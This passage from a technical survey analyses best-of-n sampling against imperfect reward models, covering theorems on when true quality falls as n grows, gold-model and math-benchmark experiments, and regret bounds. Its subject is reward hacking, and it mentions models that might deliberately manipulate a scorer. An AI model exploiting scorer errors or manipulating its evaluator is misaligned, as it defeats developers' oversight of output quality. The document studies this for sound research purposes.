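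One of the reward models, an 8-billion-parameter Skywork model, gives correct answers to grade-school mathematics questions a mean score of 6.4 with a variance of 2.2, and wrong answers a mean of 2.5 with a variance of 7.5. If these figures described a single problem with normally distributed scores, n* would be about 125. But both score distributions have a long lower tail, so accuracy could start to fall much later or not at all. In the full dataset, this reward model's average accuracy was still rising at 8,192 samples, although it fell sharply on the subset of problems where hacking occurred. The 71% figure is therefore better read as the share of cases that meet a warning condition than as the share in which more sampling does harm.

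### How many times the curve can turn

All four of Yano and colleagues' phases have at most one turning point. Theorem 1 in Khalaf and colleagues makes the same claim for a wider class of selection methods, without assuming normal scores. It has two main conditions:

1. Stronger selection must favor higher scores more. For best-of-n, the density at n₂ divided by the density at a smaller n₁ is (n₂/n₁)·u^(n₂−n₁), which rises with the quantile u.
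2. The rate at which the logarithm of the density changes with selection strength must also rise with the score. For best-of-n this rate is 1/n + log u, which does.

The theorem states that, for any bounded true reward, the average true reward of the selected answer either moves in one direction as selection gets stronger or has a single turning point. Khalaf and colleagues list four regimes, which have the same shapes as the four phases above:

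- **Monotonic improvement:** true reward keeps rising.
- **Reward hacking:** it rises and then falls, and the peak is the hacking threshold.
- **Reward grokking:** it falls and then rises.
- **Immediate decline:** it falls from the start.

The theorem's title, "Inevitability of Reward Hacking", overstates the result, since steady improvement is one of the four outcomes. In the paper's analysis, hacking happens only if true reward rises with the score at the bottom of the range and falls as the score rises at the top.

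The theorem is also too strong as stated, because a bounded true reward can produce several turns. Suppose an answer has a true reward of 1 if its score quantile is between 0.45 and 0.55 or between 0.990 and 0.995, and 0 otherwise. The average true reward of best-of-n is then as follows.

| n | 1 | 2 | 10 | 138 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average true reward | 0.105 | 0.110 | 0.049 | 0.251 | 0.007 |

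True reward rises slightly, falls, rises again and then collapses. The proof wrongly applies a theorem about averages of a fixed function to a function that changes with n.

Gui and colleagues prove that the curve of true reward against n can't have more turning points than the calibration curve. If true reward rises with the score up to some quantile and falls after it, true reward has at most one peak as n increases. It is reasonable to assume this pattern for many scorers, but a developer has to check it. HedgeTune, a method from Khalaf and colleagues for choosing n, looks for the one point where true reward stops rising. In the example above, a search that stopped at the first decline would settle on n = 2 and get less than half of the true reward available at n = 138.

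Khalaf and colleagues' conditions for the four regimes also treat n as a continuous quantity that can be close to zero. Real systems start at n = 1, which may already be past the peak, so a developer could see an immediate decline in a case that the paper's table classifies as reward hacking.

### Errors with heavy tails

Errors that are independent of quality can also make true reward fall if they have heavy tails, meaning the probability of exceeding x falls more slowly than any exponential as x grows. A standard normal error is about 700 times less likely to exceed 4 than to exceed 2. If an error's tail follows a power law with exponent 3, the error is only 8 times less likely to exceed 2x than to exceed x, however large x is. When such an error is added to a quality that varies much less, an extremely high score almost always comes from an ordinary answer with an enormous error.

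Kwa and colleagues prove a result of this kind for a rule that accepts any answer scoring above a threshold. They assume that errors are independent of quality, that errors have heavy tails in a slightly stricter sense than the one above, and that quality has a sufficiently lighter tail. As the threshold rises, the average quality of accepted answers returns to the average for all answers, so the gain from selection vanishes. If the errors instead have tails lighter than any exponential and quality has no upper bound, the average quality of accepted answers grows without limit.

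Their theorem doesn't cover best-of-n directly, but the winner of best-of-n typically scores in around the top 1/n of the model's answers, so a large n acts much like a high threshold. Gui and colleagues prove the corresponding result for best-of-n when true reward is bounded. Suppose half of a model's answers are correct, and each answer's score is 1 if it is correct or 0 if it is wrong, plus an independent error. Accuracy at very large n then depends only on the tail of the error distribution.

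| Error distribution | Accuracy as n grows without limit |
|---|---|
| Normal | Approaches 100% |
| Laplace, with scale 1 | Levels off at 73% |
| Student's t, which has power-law tails | Returns to 50% |

An answer with a very high score is either correct, or wrong with an error 1 point larger. With normal errors, that extra point becomes less likely as the score rises, so the answer is increasingly likely to be correct. With Laplace errors, the extra point makes a wrong answer less likely by the same factor however high the score is. With power-law errors, the extra point makes less difference as the score rises, and eventually almost none. For example, if the error follows a t distribution with three degrees of freedom, an answer is correct 75% of the time if it scores 2, 60% if it scores 10, and 52% if it scores 50.

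Independent heavy-tailed errors can therefore erase the benefit of selection, but as n grows without bound, they only return quality to its starting level. Accuracy can fall well below that level, as with Yano and colleagues' model, only if the errors depend on quality.

True reward may also start to fall only at sample counts larger than an experiment tests. Gui and colleagues simulated best-of-n with up to 512 samples and drew the score's errors from t distributions, in which fewer degrees of freedom mean heavier tails. With 2.5 to 6 degrees of freedom, true reward rose and then fell at every level of correlation between score and quality that they tried. With 30, it was still rising at 512 samples, although theory says it must eventually fall.

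Best-of-n avoids the most extreme failure that Kwa and colleagues found for reinforcement learning, in which a policy reaches an arbitrarily high score with almost no KL divergence. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) considers rewards whose tails fall at least as fast as exp(−x^θ), up to constants. This includes some heavy-tailed distributions when θ is below 1, but excludes power laws. For these rewards, when n is large, best-of-n can raise the reward it selects for only by an amount of order (log n)^(1/θ). The bound limits how much the score can rise, but does not guarantee that true reward improves.

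Kwa and colleagues suggest that developers using reinforcement learning can sometimes transform a heavy-tailed reward into a light-tailed or bounded one. This remedy doesn't help best-of-n if the transformation preserves the order of the scores, because best-of-n then returns the same answer.

### Whether reward models make heavy-tailed errors

The available measurements show little sign of heavy tails, but they are indirect. Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models, a 1.4-billion-parameter model and the 7-billion-parameter Starling. On 30,000 sequences of random tokens, the smaller model's scores looked roughly normal, while Starling's were ambiguous. On 16,000 sequences written by a Llama chat model, Starling's scores looked roughly normal. The Llama result is more relevant because best-of-n selects among answers that a language model writes.

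They also searched directly for text that Starling would overrate, with a method designed to find jailbreaks. The best sequence they found scored 2.24, against an average of 0.33 for Llama's own text. Llama would write that sequence with a probability of about e^(−1340), so best-of-n would never find it. A stronger search might have found text that Starling overrates even more.

These tests measure the distribution of scores, but the theorems are about errors. Kwa and colleagues argue that light-tailed scores strongly suggest light-tailed errors, since large errors would normally show up as extreme scores. Heavy-tailed scores are weaker evidence of heavy-tailed errors, because a long upper tail could consist of excellent answers. Yano and colleagues likewise point out that best-of-n can keep improving with heavy-tailed scores if most of the top-scoring answers are correct. *Best-of-Tails*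 (2026) nevertheless estimates the tail of the scores for each prompt to decide how cautiously to select. The estimate is noisy because it relies on the few highest-scoring candidates. Gui and colleagues found that a measure of spread in the upper tail of the scores did no better than chance at predicting where a limit on n would help.

With correctness labels, researchers can check directly whether the top-scoring answers are correct. Gui and colleagues did this for 13 reward models on five tasks, with 32 answers per prompt. In 6 of the 65 combinations of model and task, the top-scoring eighth of answers was correct less often than the average answer. All six were on the same set of Python programming problems. This suggests that top-scoring answers are rarely worse than average, at least with 32 answers per prompt, but it doesn't show whether heavy-tailed errors caused the six exceptions.

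Kwa and colleagues suspect that dependence between error and quality matters more than heavy-tailed errors. Independent light-tailed errors can't explain the eventual fall in gold reward that Gao and colleagues saw at OpenAI. The errors may be largest on answers with features people dislike. Kwa and colleagues also mention that OpenAI's reward models might have had heavy-tailed errors while the open models did not.

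Kwa and colleagues also give an example in which selection fails because the error depends on quality, even though the errors are light-tailed and average zero at every quality level. Quality follows a standard normal distribution, and the scorer is exactly right except for answers of middling quality, between −1 and 1, where it adds normal noise with a variance of 4. Very high scores then come almost entirely from middling answers. Kwa and colleagues state that average quality tends to 0 as the score threshold rises. The limit is actually 1, because a higher score still favors the better of the middling answers. Even so, extreme selection returns answers only one standard deviation above average, although the scorer rates every answer better than that correctly.

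## Measurements of true quality as n grows

As n grows, true reward can keep rising or rise and then fall, depending on the scorer's errors. Experiments have found both outcomes, sometimes when two different reward models scored the same answers.

### The gold-model experiment

Human ratings are the obvious way to measure true reward, but small differences take a great many of them. Suppose people prefer the selected answer to a single sample 68% of the time at one value of n and 65% of the time at a larger one. A study would need about 3,900 comparisons at each n to have an 80% chance of detecting that drop. Gao and colleagues avoided this cost by using a gold model in place of people: the 6-billion-parameter reward model behind InstructGPT, OpenAI's early instruction-following version of GPT-3. The experiment had four steps:

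1. A GPT-3 model, fine-tuned on human demonstrations, wrote pairs of answers to a broad range of instructions.
2. The gold model scored both answers in each pair, and the researchers recorded the higher-scoring one as preferred. This gave 100,000 comparisons, of which they kept 10% for testing.
3. They trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on the comparisons.
4. They sampled many answers to each prompt, selected the one with the highest proxy score, and recorded its gold score.

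As n grew, the gold score averaged over many prompts rose smoothly and then fell. Results for a single prompt were much more erratic. As an example, the paper gives the answers that a 12-million-parameter proxy selected for the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?"

| n | Selected answer, in brief | Proxy score | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Mussels, or possibly clams | −0.19 | −0.52 |
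| 3 | A pipe | 0.03 | −0.02 |
| 10 | A sponge | 0.23 | 0.48 |
| 30 | Something used for stirring | 0.65 | −0.15 |
| 100 to 1,000 | A tornado | 0.90 | −0.34 |
| 3,000 to 10,000 | A bore hole | 0.90 | 0.27 |
| 30,000 | A pothole | 0.95 | 0.55 |

The right answer appears at n = 10, but at larger n the proxy selects a tornado instead. The last row shows a weakness of the method, because the gold model scores the pothole above the sponge. The gold model is itself a proxy for human judgment, so the experiment counts its mistakes as true reward. Gao and colleagues name this as their main limitation, since they measured the gap between a proxy and its labels but not the gap between those labels and what people want.

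### A formula for the rise and fall

Gao and colleagues found that one formula fits the average gold score of best-of-n well:

R = d(α − βd), where d = √KL.

R is the gain in gold reward over a single sample, and KL is log n − (n−1)/n. The constants α and β depend on the proxy. α sets how fast gold reward rises at first, and β sets how strongly further selection reduces it. The gain peaks at d = α/(2β), where it equals α²/(4β), and returns to zero at twice that distance.

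The decline is slow as n increases because KL grows only with the logarithm of n. If a proxy's curve peaked at n = 16, the formula would give the following gains.

| n | 1 | 3 | 16 | 170 | 4,200 | 60,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the peak gain | 0% | 73% | 100% | 75% | 0% | −78% |

A developer who used ten times as many samples as at this peak would still keep three-quarters of the benefit. At 60,000 samples, though, the selected answer would be much worse than one picked at random.

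The researchers settled on the formula by trial and error, using data only up to n = 1,000, or about 6 nats. They then ran best-of-n with up to 60,000 samples, about 10 nats, and the formula accurately predicted the new gold scores, which is a reason to trust it despite how they found it. They found no comparable formula for the proxy score, which rises almost in proportion to d but slows slightly as d grows.

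The initial rise is proportional to √KL, which agrees with the later result of Choi and colleagues. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to answers unlike those in the proxy's training data, such as unusually long ones. They also note that the formula implies an unlimited loss under extreme optimization. The formula must fail before that point for best-of-n, because selection can't do worse than the model's worst answer.

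For reinforcement learning, the formula R = d(α − β log d) fit better, with its own values of α and β. The penalty grows with log d instead of d, so gold reward shifts from rising to falling more gradually as KL increases.

### Reward-model size, data and policy size

With the data fixed at 90,000 comparisons, α and β changed smoothly, roughly with the logarithm of the proxy's parameter count. Larger proxies had a smaller β and a higher peak in gold reward. The trend was regular enough for the researchers to predict the peak for a given proxy size. It did not extend below 3 million parameters. The researchers left out two models smaller than that, which ranked answers hardly better than chance.

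More data also raised gold scores and reduced the later decline, but only above a threshold. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size learned almost nothing, and repeating the same data made little difference. Random guessing gives a loss of 0.693 on this task, and one pass over 2,000 comparisons lowered it only to 0.686. Four passes over the same comparisons gave 0.684, while one pass over 8,000 different comparisons gave 0.655. The researchers also suspected, on weak evidence, that two proxies with equal loss on held-out comparisons would withstand selection equally well, whatever their size and data.

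Gold reward peaked at almost the same KL whether the model writing the answers had 1.2 billion or 6 billion parameters. This was unexpected, because a more capable model might find flaws in a proxy sooner, which could make its gold reward peak earlier. The gap between proxy and gold scores was also nearly the same for both models. The larger model started from better answers and gained less from selection. Two model sizes are too few to establish a trend, and both are small by current standards.

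Khalaf and colleagues repeated the design with open models. A 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model generated 12,600 answers to each prompt, and AlpacaRM, a reward model trained on human preferences, supplied the gold scores. The proxies had only 44 million parameters and were trained on 10,000 to 80,000 comparisons. Some were trained on data with 25% label noise to simulate disagreement between human annotators, whereas Gao and colleagues had used labels that always agreed with the gold model. Gold reward again rose and then fell in some runs. This pattern therefore also occurs outside OpenAI's models, although such small proxies make it easier to produce.

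### Tests with known correct answers

Researchers don't need a gold model when questions have known answers. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, generated about 20,000 answers to each question and repeatedly drew 8,192 of them for best-of-n. They used four reward models and several small language models. The table gives their results on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems. Each figure is the relative change in accuracy from a single sample to best-of-8,192, so −5.6% would take a model from 80% to about 75.5%.

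| Model writing the answers | OASST (1.4B) | Gemma-RM (2B) | Llama-RM (3B) | ArmoRM (8B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-Mini | −5.6% | +4.1% | +12.1% | +13.1% |
| Phi-3-Small | −3.1% | +1.2% | +5.7% | +5.9% |
| Llama-3-3B | −4.4% | +11.5% | +27.4% | +30.5% |
| Mistral-7B | −12.1% | +22.5% | +58.3% | +63.7% |

With OASST, a general chat reward model from the OpenAssistant project, accuracy for all four models improved over the first few samples, then fell below what they achieved without selection. The other three reward models improved accuracy in every case, even with more than 8,000 samples.

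The pattern was similar on two other tests, the harder MATH problems and college-level multiple-choice questions from MMLU. Across all three tests, OASST lowered accuracy in 9 of 11 combinations of model and test, though several of these losses were within the margin of error. The other three reward models raised accuracy in all 33 of their combinations, and Llama-RM more than doubled Mistral-7B's accuracy on MATH. However, these figures only compare best-of-8,192 with a single sample, so they don't show whether accuracy peaked at a smaller n and then fell.

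*From Curiosity to Caution* (Yu, Wu and Block, 2026) reports both the peak and the endpoint. A 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 model wrote up to 512 answers per question, and a small OpenAssistant reward model built on DeBERTa chose among them. This reward model is a different network from the one Huang and colleagues used.

| Test | Highest accuracy at any n | Accuracy at n = 512 |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.3% | 71.5% |
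| MATH-500 | 11.5% | 8.5% |
| BigBench-Hard (varied reasoning tasks) | 17.3% | 1.7% |

The collapse on BigBench-Hard, the most dramatic of these results, probably overstates how much selection damaged the reasoning. One published prompt required the model to give its final answer on a line in a fixed format. Yu and colleagues found that answers with very high scores often did not follow the required format. They also note that on easier problems most responses contained the correct answer, but some did not present it as instructed. At n = 512, half of the selected answers come from the top 0.14% by score. If the reward model gives its highest scores to a style of answer that omits the final line, nearly all the selected answers can be marked wrong regardless of their reasoning. Failing to follow an instruction is still a failure, and selection by the reward model favored it, but an accuracy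 of 1.7% does not mean that 98.3% of the selected answers contained bad reasoning.

Some of the selected answers were wrong. In one problem, Sarah does 400 pounds of laundry, four times as much as David, and Raymond does half as much as Sarah. The highest-scoring of 1,000 answers halved David's laundry instead of Sarah's, and so gave the difference between Raymond and David as 50 pounds instead of 100. This answer was long, used numbered steps, and lacked the required final line. On another problem, the reward model ranked a short, correct and properly formatted answer 976th out of 1,000.

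### Why some reward models show no decline

At large n, the accuracy of best-of-n depends on whether the very highest scores go to correct or wrong answers. Huang and colleagues plotted the scores that four reward models gave to one model's answers to a single GSM8K problem. ArmoRM gave its highest score to a correct answer, and no wrong answer scored higher, so with enough samples best-of-n would always be right on that problem. ArmoRM also separated correct from wrong answers far better than the other three reward models did. The problem was chosen as an illustration, but the result is consistent with ArmoRM's large gains on the whole test.

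A larger reward model doesn't always do better. Huang and colleagues compared four reward models, and the smallest did worst, as the results of Gao and colleagues would suggest, but the four also differed in their training data and methods. ArmoRM, the largest, did best on GSM8K, but the much smaller Llama-RM did better on MATH with every model tested. With Mistral-7B, Llama-RM raised accuracy on MATH by 133%, compared with 102% for ArmoRM. Newer reward models don't necessarily do better either. Yu and colleagues also tried two small Skywork reward models from 2025 on GSM8K. With both, accuracy rose and then fell as n grew, and both did worse than the older OpenAssistant model.

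The size of the change also depends on the model writing the answers. Phi-3-Small gained at most 5.9% on GSM8K and lost at most 3.1%, while Mistral-7B gained up to 63.7% and lost up to 12.1%. A model that already answers most questions correctly has less to gain from selection and writes fewer wrong answers for the reward model to overrate.

Whether accuracy falls as n grows can depend on whether the reward model's input includes the question. Gui and colleagues had Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct write 256 answers to each problem in GSM8K and MATH-500, then scored the same answers with four reward models. When the input included both question and answer, none of the eight accuracy curves, one for each reward model on each dataset, showed a statistically significant decline by n = 256. When the input included only the answer, one of the reward models, a Tulu model, produced a clear decline on MATH-500.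 Accuracy peaked at n = 4 instead of n = 64, and by n = 256 it had fallen 6.0 percentage points from that peak (95% interval 3.2 to 8.8).

The unfamiliar layout seems to have done more harm than the missing question. When the researchers hid the question but kept the usual structure of a conversation, the significant decline disappeared. The same reward model can therefore pass a test at one company and fail in another company's system because the two format its input differently.

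With reasonably good reward models and questions that have checkable answers, true quality often does not decline as n grows within the range developers are likely to use. The Skywork curve from Yano and colleagues is further evidence of this, as it was still rising at 8,192 samples.

### Larger samples, human raters and stronger models

True quality that rises throughout an experiment may still fall at larger n. Gui and colleagues prove that if two reward models differ only in how they treat a fraction δ of answers at the top of the ranking, their best-of-n accuracies differ by at most n·δ. Suppose a reward model gives its highest scores to answers with a fatal flaw, and 1 answer in 100,000 has it. At n = 256, the flaw changes accuracy by at most 0.26 percentage points, too little for most experiments to detect. At n = 100,000, best-of-n would return a flawed answer about 63% of the time.

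An average curve can also hide a decline in quality on some problems, as the Skywork curve did. A developer who uses such a curve to pick one n for all problems will choose a value that is too large for some of them.

Much less evidence exists for open-ended answers, which have no answer key. Huang and colleagues tested 128 questions from AlpacaEval, a benchmark of general instructions, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge, but the results were too noisy to separate best-of-n from their own more cautious method. WebGPT used human raters and a 175-billion-parameter model but stopped at 64 samples. Some gold-model scores have clearly started to fall only when n reached the thousands, so WebGPT's good result is little evidence of what happens at much larger n.

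The answers studied by Gao, Khalaf, Huang and Yu, and those in Gui's 256-answer pools, came from models with at most 7 billion parameters. Today's frontier models are far more capable, so these results may be too pessimistic or too optimistic for them. Stronger models make fewer mistakes, which leaves fewer bad answers to select, but their wrong answers may be harder for a reward model to recognize. Gao and colleagues warned that their formula might break down once models could deliberately manipulate the scorer, which the GPT-3 models in their experiment could not do.

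## Guarantees on how many samples an imperfect score can bear

Experiments show the n at which true quality peaked for particular pairs of model and reward model, but a developer with a different pair has to choose n without that measurement. Two groups of theorists have worked out what best-of-n can guarantee when the reward model is known only to be accurate on typical answers. Huang and colleagues concluded that best-of-n is suboptimal for every n. Sriraman and Block replied that with the right n it is close to the best possible method. Both results can hold because the two groups measure success differently.

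### The sample-and-evaluate framework

Both groups restrict what an algorithm can do with a prompt. It can draw responses from π_ref and look up the proxy score r̂ of each one. Huang and colleagues also let it look up a response's probability under π_ref, which best-of-n doesn't use. The algorithm has no access to the true reward r*. Both groups measure its efficiency by the number of draws, n.

Huang and colleagues assume that both rewards lie in a fixed range, here 0 to 1, and measure the reward model's error by

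ε² = average of (r̂(y) − r*(y))², with y drawn from π_ref.

This average covers the answers the model typically writes, so a small ε still allows a large error on a rare answer. A scorer that is wrong by 1 on one answer in 10,000 and right on the rest has ε = 0.01.

Regret is the average true reward of some better policy, called the comparator, minus that of the algorithm. The comparator might be a policy that always answers correctly. How hard it is to match depends on coverage, which Huang and colleagues measure with the coefficient

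C = average of π*(y) / π_ref(y), with y drawn from the comparator π*.

A larger C means worse coverage. If 5% of a model's answers are correct, and the comparator gives only those answers in their original proportions, every density ratio is 20 and so C = 20.

Huang and colleagues prove that every algorithm in this framework has regret of at least ε·√C/4 on some problems, even with unlimited samples. This is because the scorer's errors may all fall on the answers the comparator favors. If those answers make up a fraction 1/C of what the model writes, the score for each can be off by ε·√C while the scorer's average error stays within ε.

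### The bound for best-of-n

For best-of-n, Huang and colleagues prove that regret is at most a constant times

C·log(1/ε)/n + ε·√n,

once n is larger than roughly C·log(1/ε).

The first term is the loss from drawing too few samples. If the comparator makes an answer much more than n times as likely as π_ref does, n draws from π_ref will often miss it. Since the comparator's average density ratio is C, at most a fraction C/n of its answers can have ratios above n.

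The second term is the loss from relying on an imperfect scorer. Best-of-n multiplies the probability of some answers by up to n, and the scorer's errors may be concentrated on exactly those answers. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the average error on selected answers is at most ε times the square root of the average squared density ratio, and that square root is at most √n. If scores never tie, the average squared ratio is n²/(2n−1), or about n/2, so the average error on answers from best-of-100 is at most 7.1 times ε.

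The table gives both terms for C = 20 and ε = 0.01. It leaves out the logarithm and the unknown constants, so only the orders of magnitude are meaningful.

| n | Search term, C/n | Error term, ε·√n |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1.00 | 0.04 |
| 160 | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| 1,000 | 0.02 | 0.32 |
| 10,000 | 0.002 | 1.00 |

The two terms are equal when n = (C/ε)^(2/3), which is about 160 here. Regret is then of order (C·ε²)^(1/3), or 0.13, while the unavoidable regret is of order ε·√C, or 0.04. The ratio between them grows as reward models improve. Reducing ε by a factor of 1,000 reduces the unavoidable regret by the same factor, but reduces the best-of-n bound by a factor of only 100.

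At n = 10,000 the error term is as large as the whole range of rewards, so the bound guarantees nothing. This is realistic for the scorer that is wrong about one answer in 10,000, because best-of-10,000 returns that answer more than half the time if the scorer overrates it.

In *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens*, Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues (2025) derive a different bound, which grows with the reward model's largest error on any response. Such a bound guarantees almost nothing if the scorer is wrong by 1 on a single answer in a million. Huang and colleagues' error term for the same scorer is only 0.01 at n = 100, because best-of-100 almost never draws that answer.

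### Problems where large n does harm

An upper bound may be too pessimistic, so Huang and colleagues also construct problems where best-of-n does this badly. One such problem has only three possible answers. With n = 100, C = 20 and ε = 0.05, their construction gives the following values.

| Answer | Share of the model's answers | Proxy score | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.5% | 0 | 0 |
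| Best | 5% | 0.84 | 1 |
| Overrated | 0.5% | 1 | 0.5 |

Best-of-n returns the overrated answer whenever it draws one. The average true reward is 0.05 for a single sample, peaks at 0.84 when n = 60, and falls to 0.80 at n = 100 and 0.50 at n = 1,000. The same construction works for other values of n if each draw gives the overrated answer with probability 1/(2n) and the score overstates its reward by ε·√n, up to the limit of 1. Best-of-n then returns that answer at least 39% of the time, so the loss does grow in proportion to √n.

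A second construction shows that tuning n can't bring regret down to the unavoidable level. The model writes answer number i with probability 3/4^i, so later answers are rarer, and the comparator gives it with probability 1/2^i. The comparator's density ratio doubles with each answer until it reaches a cap. With a cap of 1,024, the average ratio is only 4.3. A small n misses rare answers that the comparator uses, while a large n makes the selection more vulnerable to errors on them. Huang and colleagues prove that for every n there is a problem of this kind where regret is at least of order ε^(2/3), ignoring logarithms.

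The rewards in this construction can change with n, so the theorem rules out any formula that sets n from C and ε alone. Some n may still do well on a particular problem. Huang and colleagues call best-of-n suboptimal because their alternative selection rule, InferenceTimePessimism, keeps regret within a constant factor of the unavoidable minimum.

Best-of-n does much better when the comparator's largest density ratio is close to its average. The search term then shrinks exponentially with n, and a tuned n brings regret down to the unavoidable level, up to a logarithmic factor. Questions with right and wrong answers meet this condition, because a comparator that gives only the model's correct answers, in their original proportions, has the same ratio for all of them. If that ratio is 20 and ε is 0.01, about 92 samples are enough for a regret of order 0.1. Huang and colleagues suspect this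 is why their method rarely had a clear advantage over best-of-n in their tests, which all had right and wrong answers.

### The reply based on win rate

Sriraman and Block (Conference on Learning Theory, 2026) object to this analysis's use of r* and squared error. For open-ended answers, the only evidence about r* is people's choices between pairs of answers, which don't determine its numerical value. Squared error also depends on the scale of the scores, which doesn't affect which answer best-of-n returns.

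They therefore measure success by win rate, the chance that the selected answer has a higher true reward than a fresh draw from π_ref, with a tie counting as half. They measure the reward model by its pairwise error, ε_pair, the share of pairs drawn from π_ref that r̂ and r* order differently. A pair counts as half an error if only one of the two rewards ties its answers. Small errors in the scores don't guarantee a small pairwise error, or the reverse. If most answers are almost equally good, for example, tiny score errors can misorder many pairs.

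Their coverage term is the part of the comparator's probability that no capped policy can match. A capped policy can make each answer at most M times as likely as π_ref does. For instance, if the comparator gives one answer with probability 0.5 and π_ref gives it with probability 0.001, a policy with a cap of M = 100 can give it with probability at most 0.1. The coverage term is then 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4.

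With these definitions, the win-rate regret of best-of-n is at most about n·ε_pair plus the coverage term, where M is n divided by a logarithm. The proof has three steps:

1. Replace the comparator with the closest policy that makes no answer more than M times likelier. This costs at most the coverage term.
2. Imitate that capped policy by picking among n draws from π_ref, which fails with a probability of about e^(−n/M). On the same draws, best-of-n picks an answer with at least as high a proxy score.
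3. Convert win rates under r̂ into win rates under r*.

The scorer's errors enter in the last step. Let ℓ(y) be the chance that r̂ and r* disagree when y meets a fresh draw from π_ref. Averaged over the model's ordinary answers, ℓ(y) is ε_pair. Best-of-n reweights those answers by the density ratio w(y), which is never more than n, so

average of ℓ over selected answers = average of w·ℓ over π_ref ≤ n·ε_pair.

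If a scorer misorders one pair in 1,000, for example, the true win rate of best-of-100 is at most 10 percentage points below its win rate under the proxy score. Without ties, the proxy win rate is 99%, so the true win rate must be at least 89%.

The guarantee is much weaker for less accurate scorers. For one that misorders 17% of pairs, like the scorer in Gui and colleagues' simulation, the inequality guarantees a win rate of only 33% at n = 2, which is worse than choosing at random. The bound must cover the case where every error involves a top-scoring answer, which is not true of most reward models.

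Sriraman and Block also prove that no algorithm can do much better than tuned best-of-n across all problems. For any algorithm, there is a problem on which its win-rate regret is at least on the order of M·ε_pair plus the coverage term, at the best choice of M. Tuned best-of-n is therefore optimal up to a logarithmic factor. It doesn't waste samples either, since even with a perfect scorer, matching a comparator that makes good answers M times more likely can take on the order of M draws.

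These results compare the selected answer with the model's own ordinary answers. If the comparison is with a different model's answers, the error term is multiplied by the largest density ratio between that model and π_ref. If that model gives each token of one 500-token answer a 10% higher probability than π_ref does, this ratio is at least 5 × 10^20. The theorem is therefore of little use for benchmarks that compare long answers with those of a stronger model.

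### Rare outcomes with large effects

The choice between win rate and expected reward matters only when answers can have more than two levels of quality. If every answer is either right or wrong, the two measures are equivalent up to a constant factor, and both groups find that tuned best-of-n is near-optimal.

With graded quality, average true reward and win rate can diverge sharply. In the three-answer example, going from 100 samples to 1,000 cuts the average true reward from 0.80 to 0.50 but lowers the win rate only from 96% to 95%. The overrated answer is half as good as the best one, yet it beats the ordinary answers that make up most of what the model writes. Sriraman and Block say that best-of-n can be optimal for win rate because problems like those of Huang and colleagues hardly affect it.

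They also prove that their assumptions can't guarantee a good expected reward. If rewards have no upper limit, any algorithm's expected-reward regret can be arbitrarily large even when the pairwise error and the coverage term are both close to zero. In their construction, the scorer gives its highest score to a group of answers, of which a tiny fraction are worthless and the rest extremely valuable. An algorithm that only occasionally picks a worthless answer can still lose an arbitrarily large amount of expected reward.

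Win rate is a poor guide when a rare failure would be catastrophic. Suppose a model writes a dangerous answer once in 10,000 attempts, and the scorer ranks that answer above all others but orders the rest correctly. The scorer misorders only about 2 pairs in 10,000. Best-of-100 returns the dangerous answer about 1% of the time, which lowers its win rate from 99% to 98%. The drop would be the same if the answer were useless rather than deadly. If the harm is 1,000 times as large as the usual benefit of selection, the expected harm is about ten times the benefit, and users would be better off with a single unselected answer.

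The expected-reward bound does reflect this danger. On a scale from 0 for the dangerous answer to 1 for the best one, the usual benefit of selection is about 0.001, while the error term at n = 100 is 0.1.

Nobody observes r* directly, as Sriraman and Block point out, but a bad answer does real harm even if preference data doesn't record how much. People would nearly always choose an ordinary answer over either a useless one or a lethal one, so the two bad answers would look much the same in the data. Win rate is a reasonable aim for style or general helpfulness. For an intolerable failure, the cap of n on the density ratio is more useful than either regret bound, because it holds however highly the scorer rates the failure.

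### Choosing n without knowing the error

Both groups agree that best-of-n overoptimizes if n is too large, and that the right n depends on coverage and on the reward model's error. A developer usually knows neither, and both can vary from prompt to prompt. Under Huang and colleagues' formula, misjudging ε by a factor of 10 changes the recommended n by a factor of about 4.6. One group proposes InferenceTimePessimism and the other proposes top-quantile selection. Both rules let a developer draw more samples without selecting more strongly, but each has a setting whose best value depends on the same unknowns.

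The errors that matter at large n are rare, so measuring them well enough requires checking many answers. To be 95% confident that a scorer badly misjudges fewer than one answer in 10,000, a developer would have to check about 30,000 answers and find no such mistake. If those answers were spread over many prompts, the check still would not determine the right n for any one of them, because the bounds apply to one prompt at a time.

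Earlier theory takes the reward model's accuracy as given, as Hanneke, Wang and Xu (2026) point out in *Towards a theory of inference-time alignment with unknown rewards*. They work out how much labelled data is enough to learn to select well when every answer is either good or bad. Their method learns to pick the better of two answers, then compares all pairs among k candidates and returns the one with the most wins. If at least 5% of the model's answers to each prompt are good, 106 candidates are enough for a failure rate of 1%. These form 5,565 pairs, and the proof requires the learned comparison to be right on every pair with one good and one bad answer, so it allows an error on fewer than about one pair in a million. The training data required by the proof grows roughly with k², so doubling the number of candidates would take about four times as much labelled data to keep the same guarantee.

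## Resampling until a test or verifier accepts

The guarantees for best-of-n concern a score that ranks answers. Programmers and mathematicians often have something simpler, a pass-or-fail check such as a test suite or a proof checker. The model can then keep trying until something passes:

1. Draw an answer from π_ref and run the check on it.
2. If the answer passes, return it and stop.
3. If it fails, discard it and try again, up to a limit of n attempts.

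If all n attempts fail, the system returns nothing. Every passing answer counts the same, so an extreme score gives an answer no advantage, whereas in best-of-n it can. The danger is that a wrong answer passes and ends the search.

### The chance that some attempt is correct

In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) measured what they call coverage, the share of problems for which at least one of many independent attempts is correct. Coverage in this sense grows with the number of attempts, unlike the coefficient C in the theory of best-of-n.

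| Model and task | One attempt | Many attempts |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct on SWE-bench Lite (real software issues) | 15.9% | 56% (250 attempts) |
| Gemma-2B on CodeContests (competitive programming) | 0.02% | 7.1% (10,000 attempts) |
| Pythia-160M on MATH | 0.27% | 57% (10,000 attempts) |

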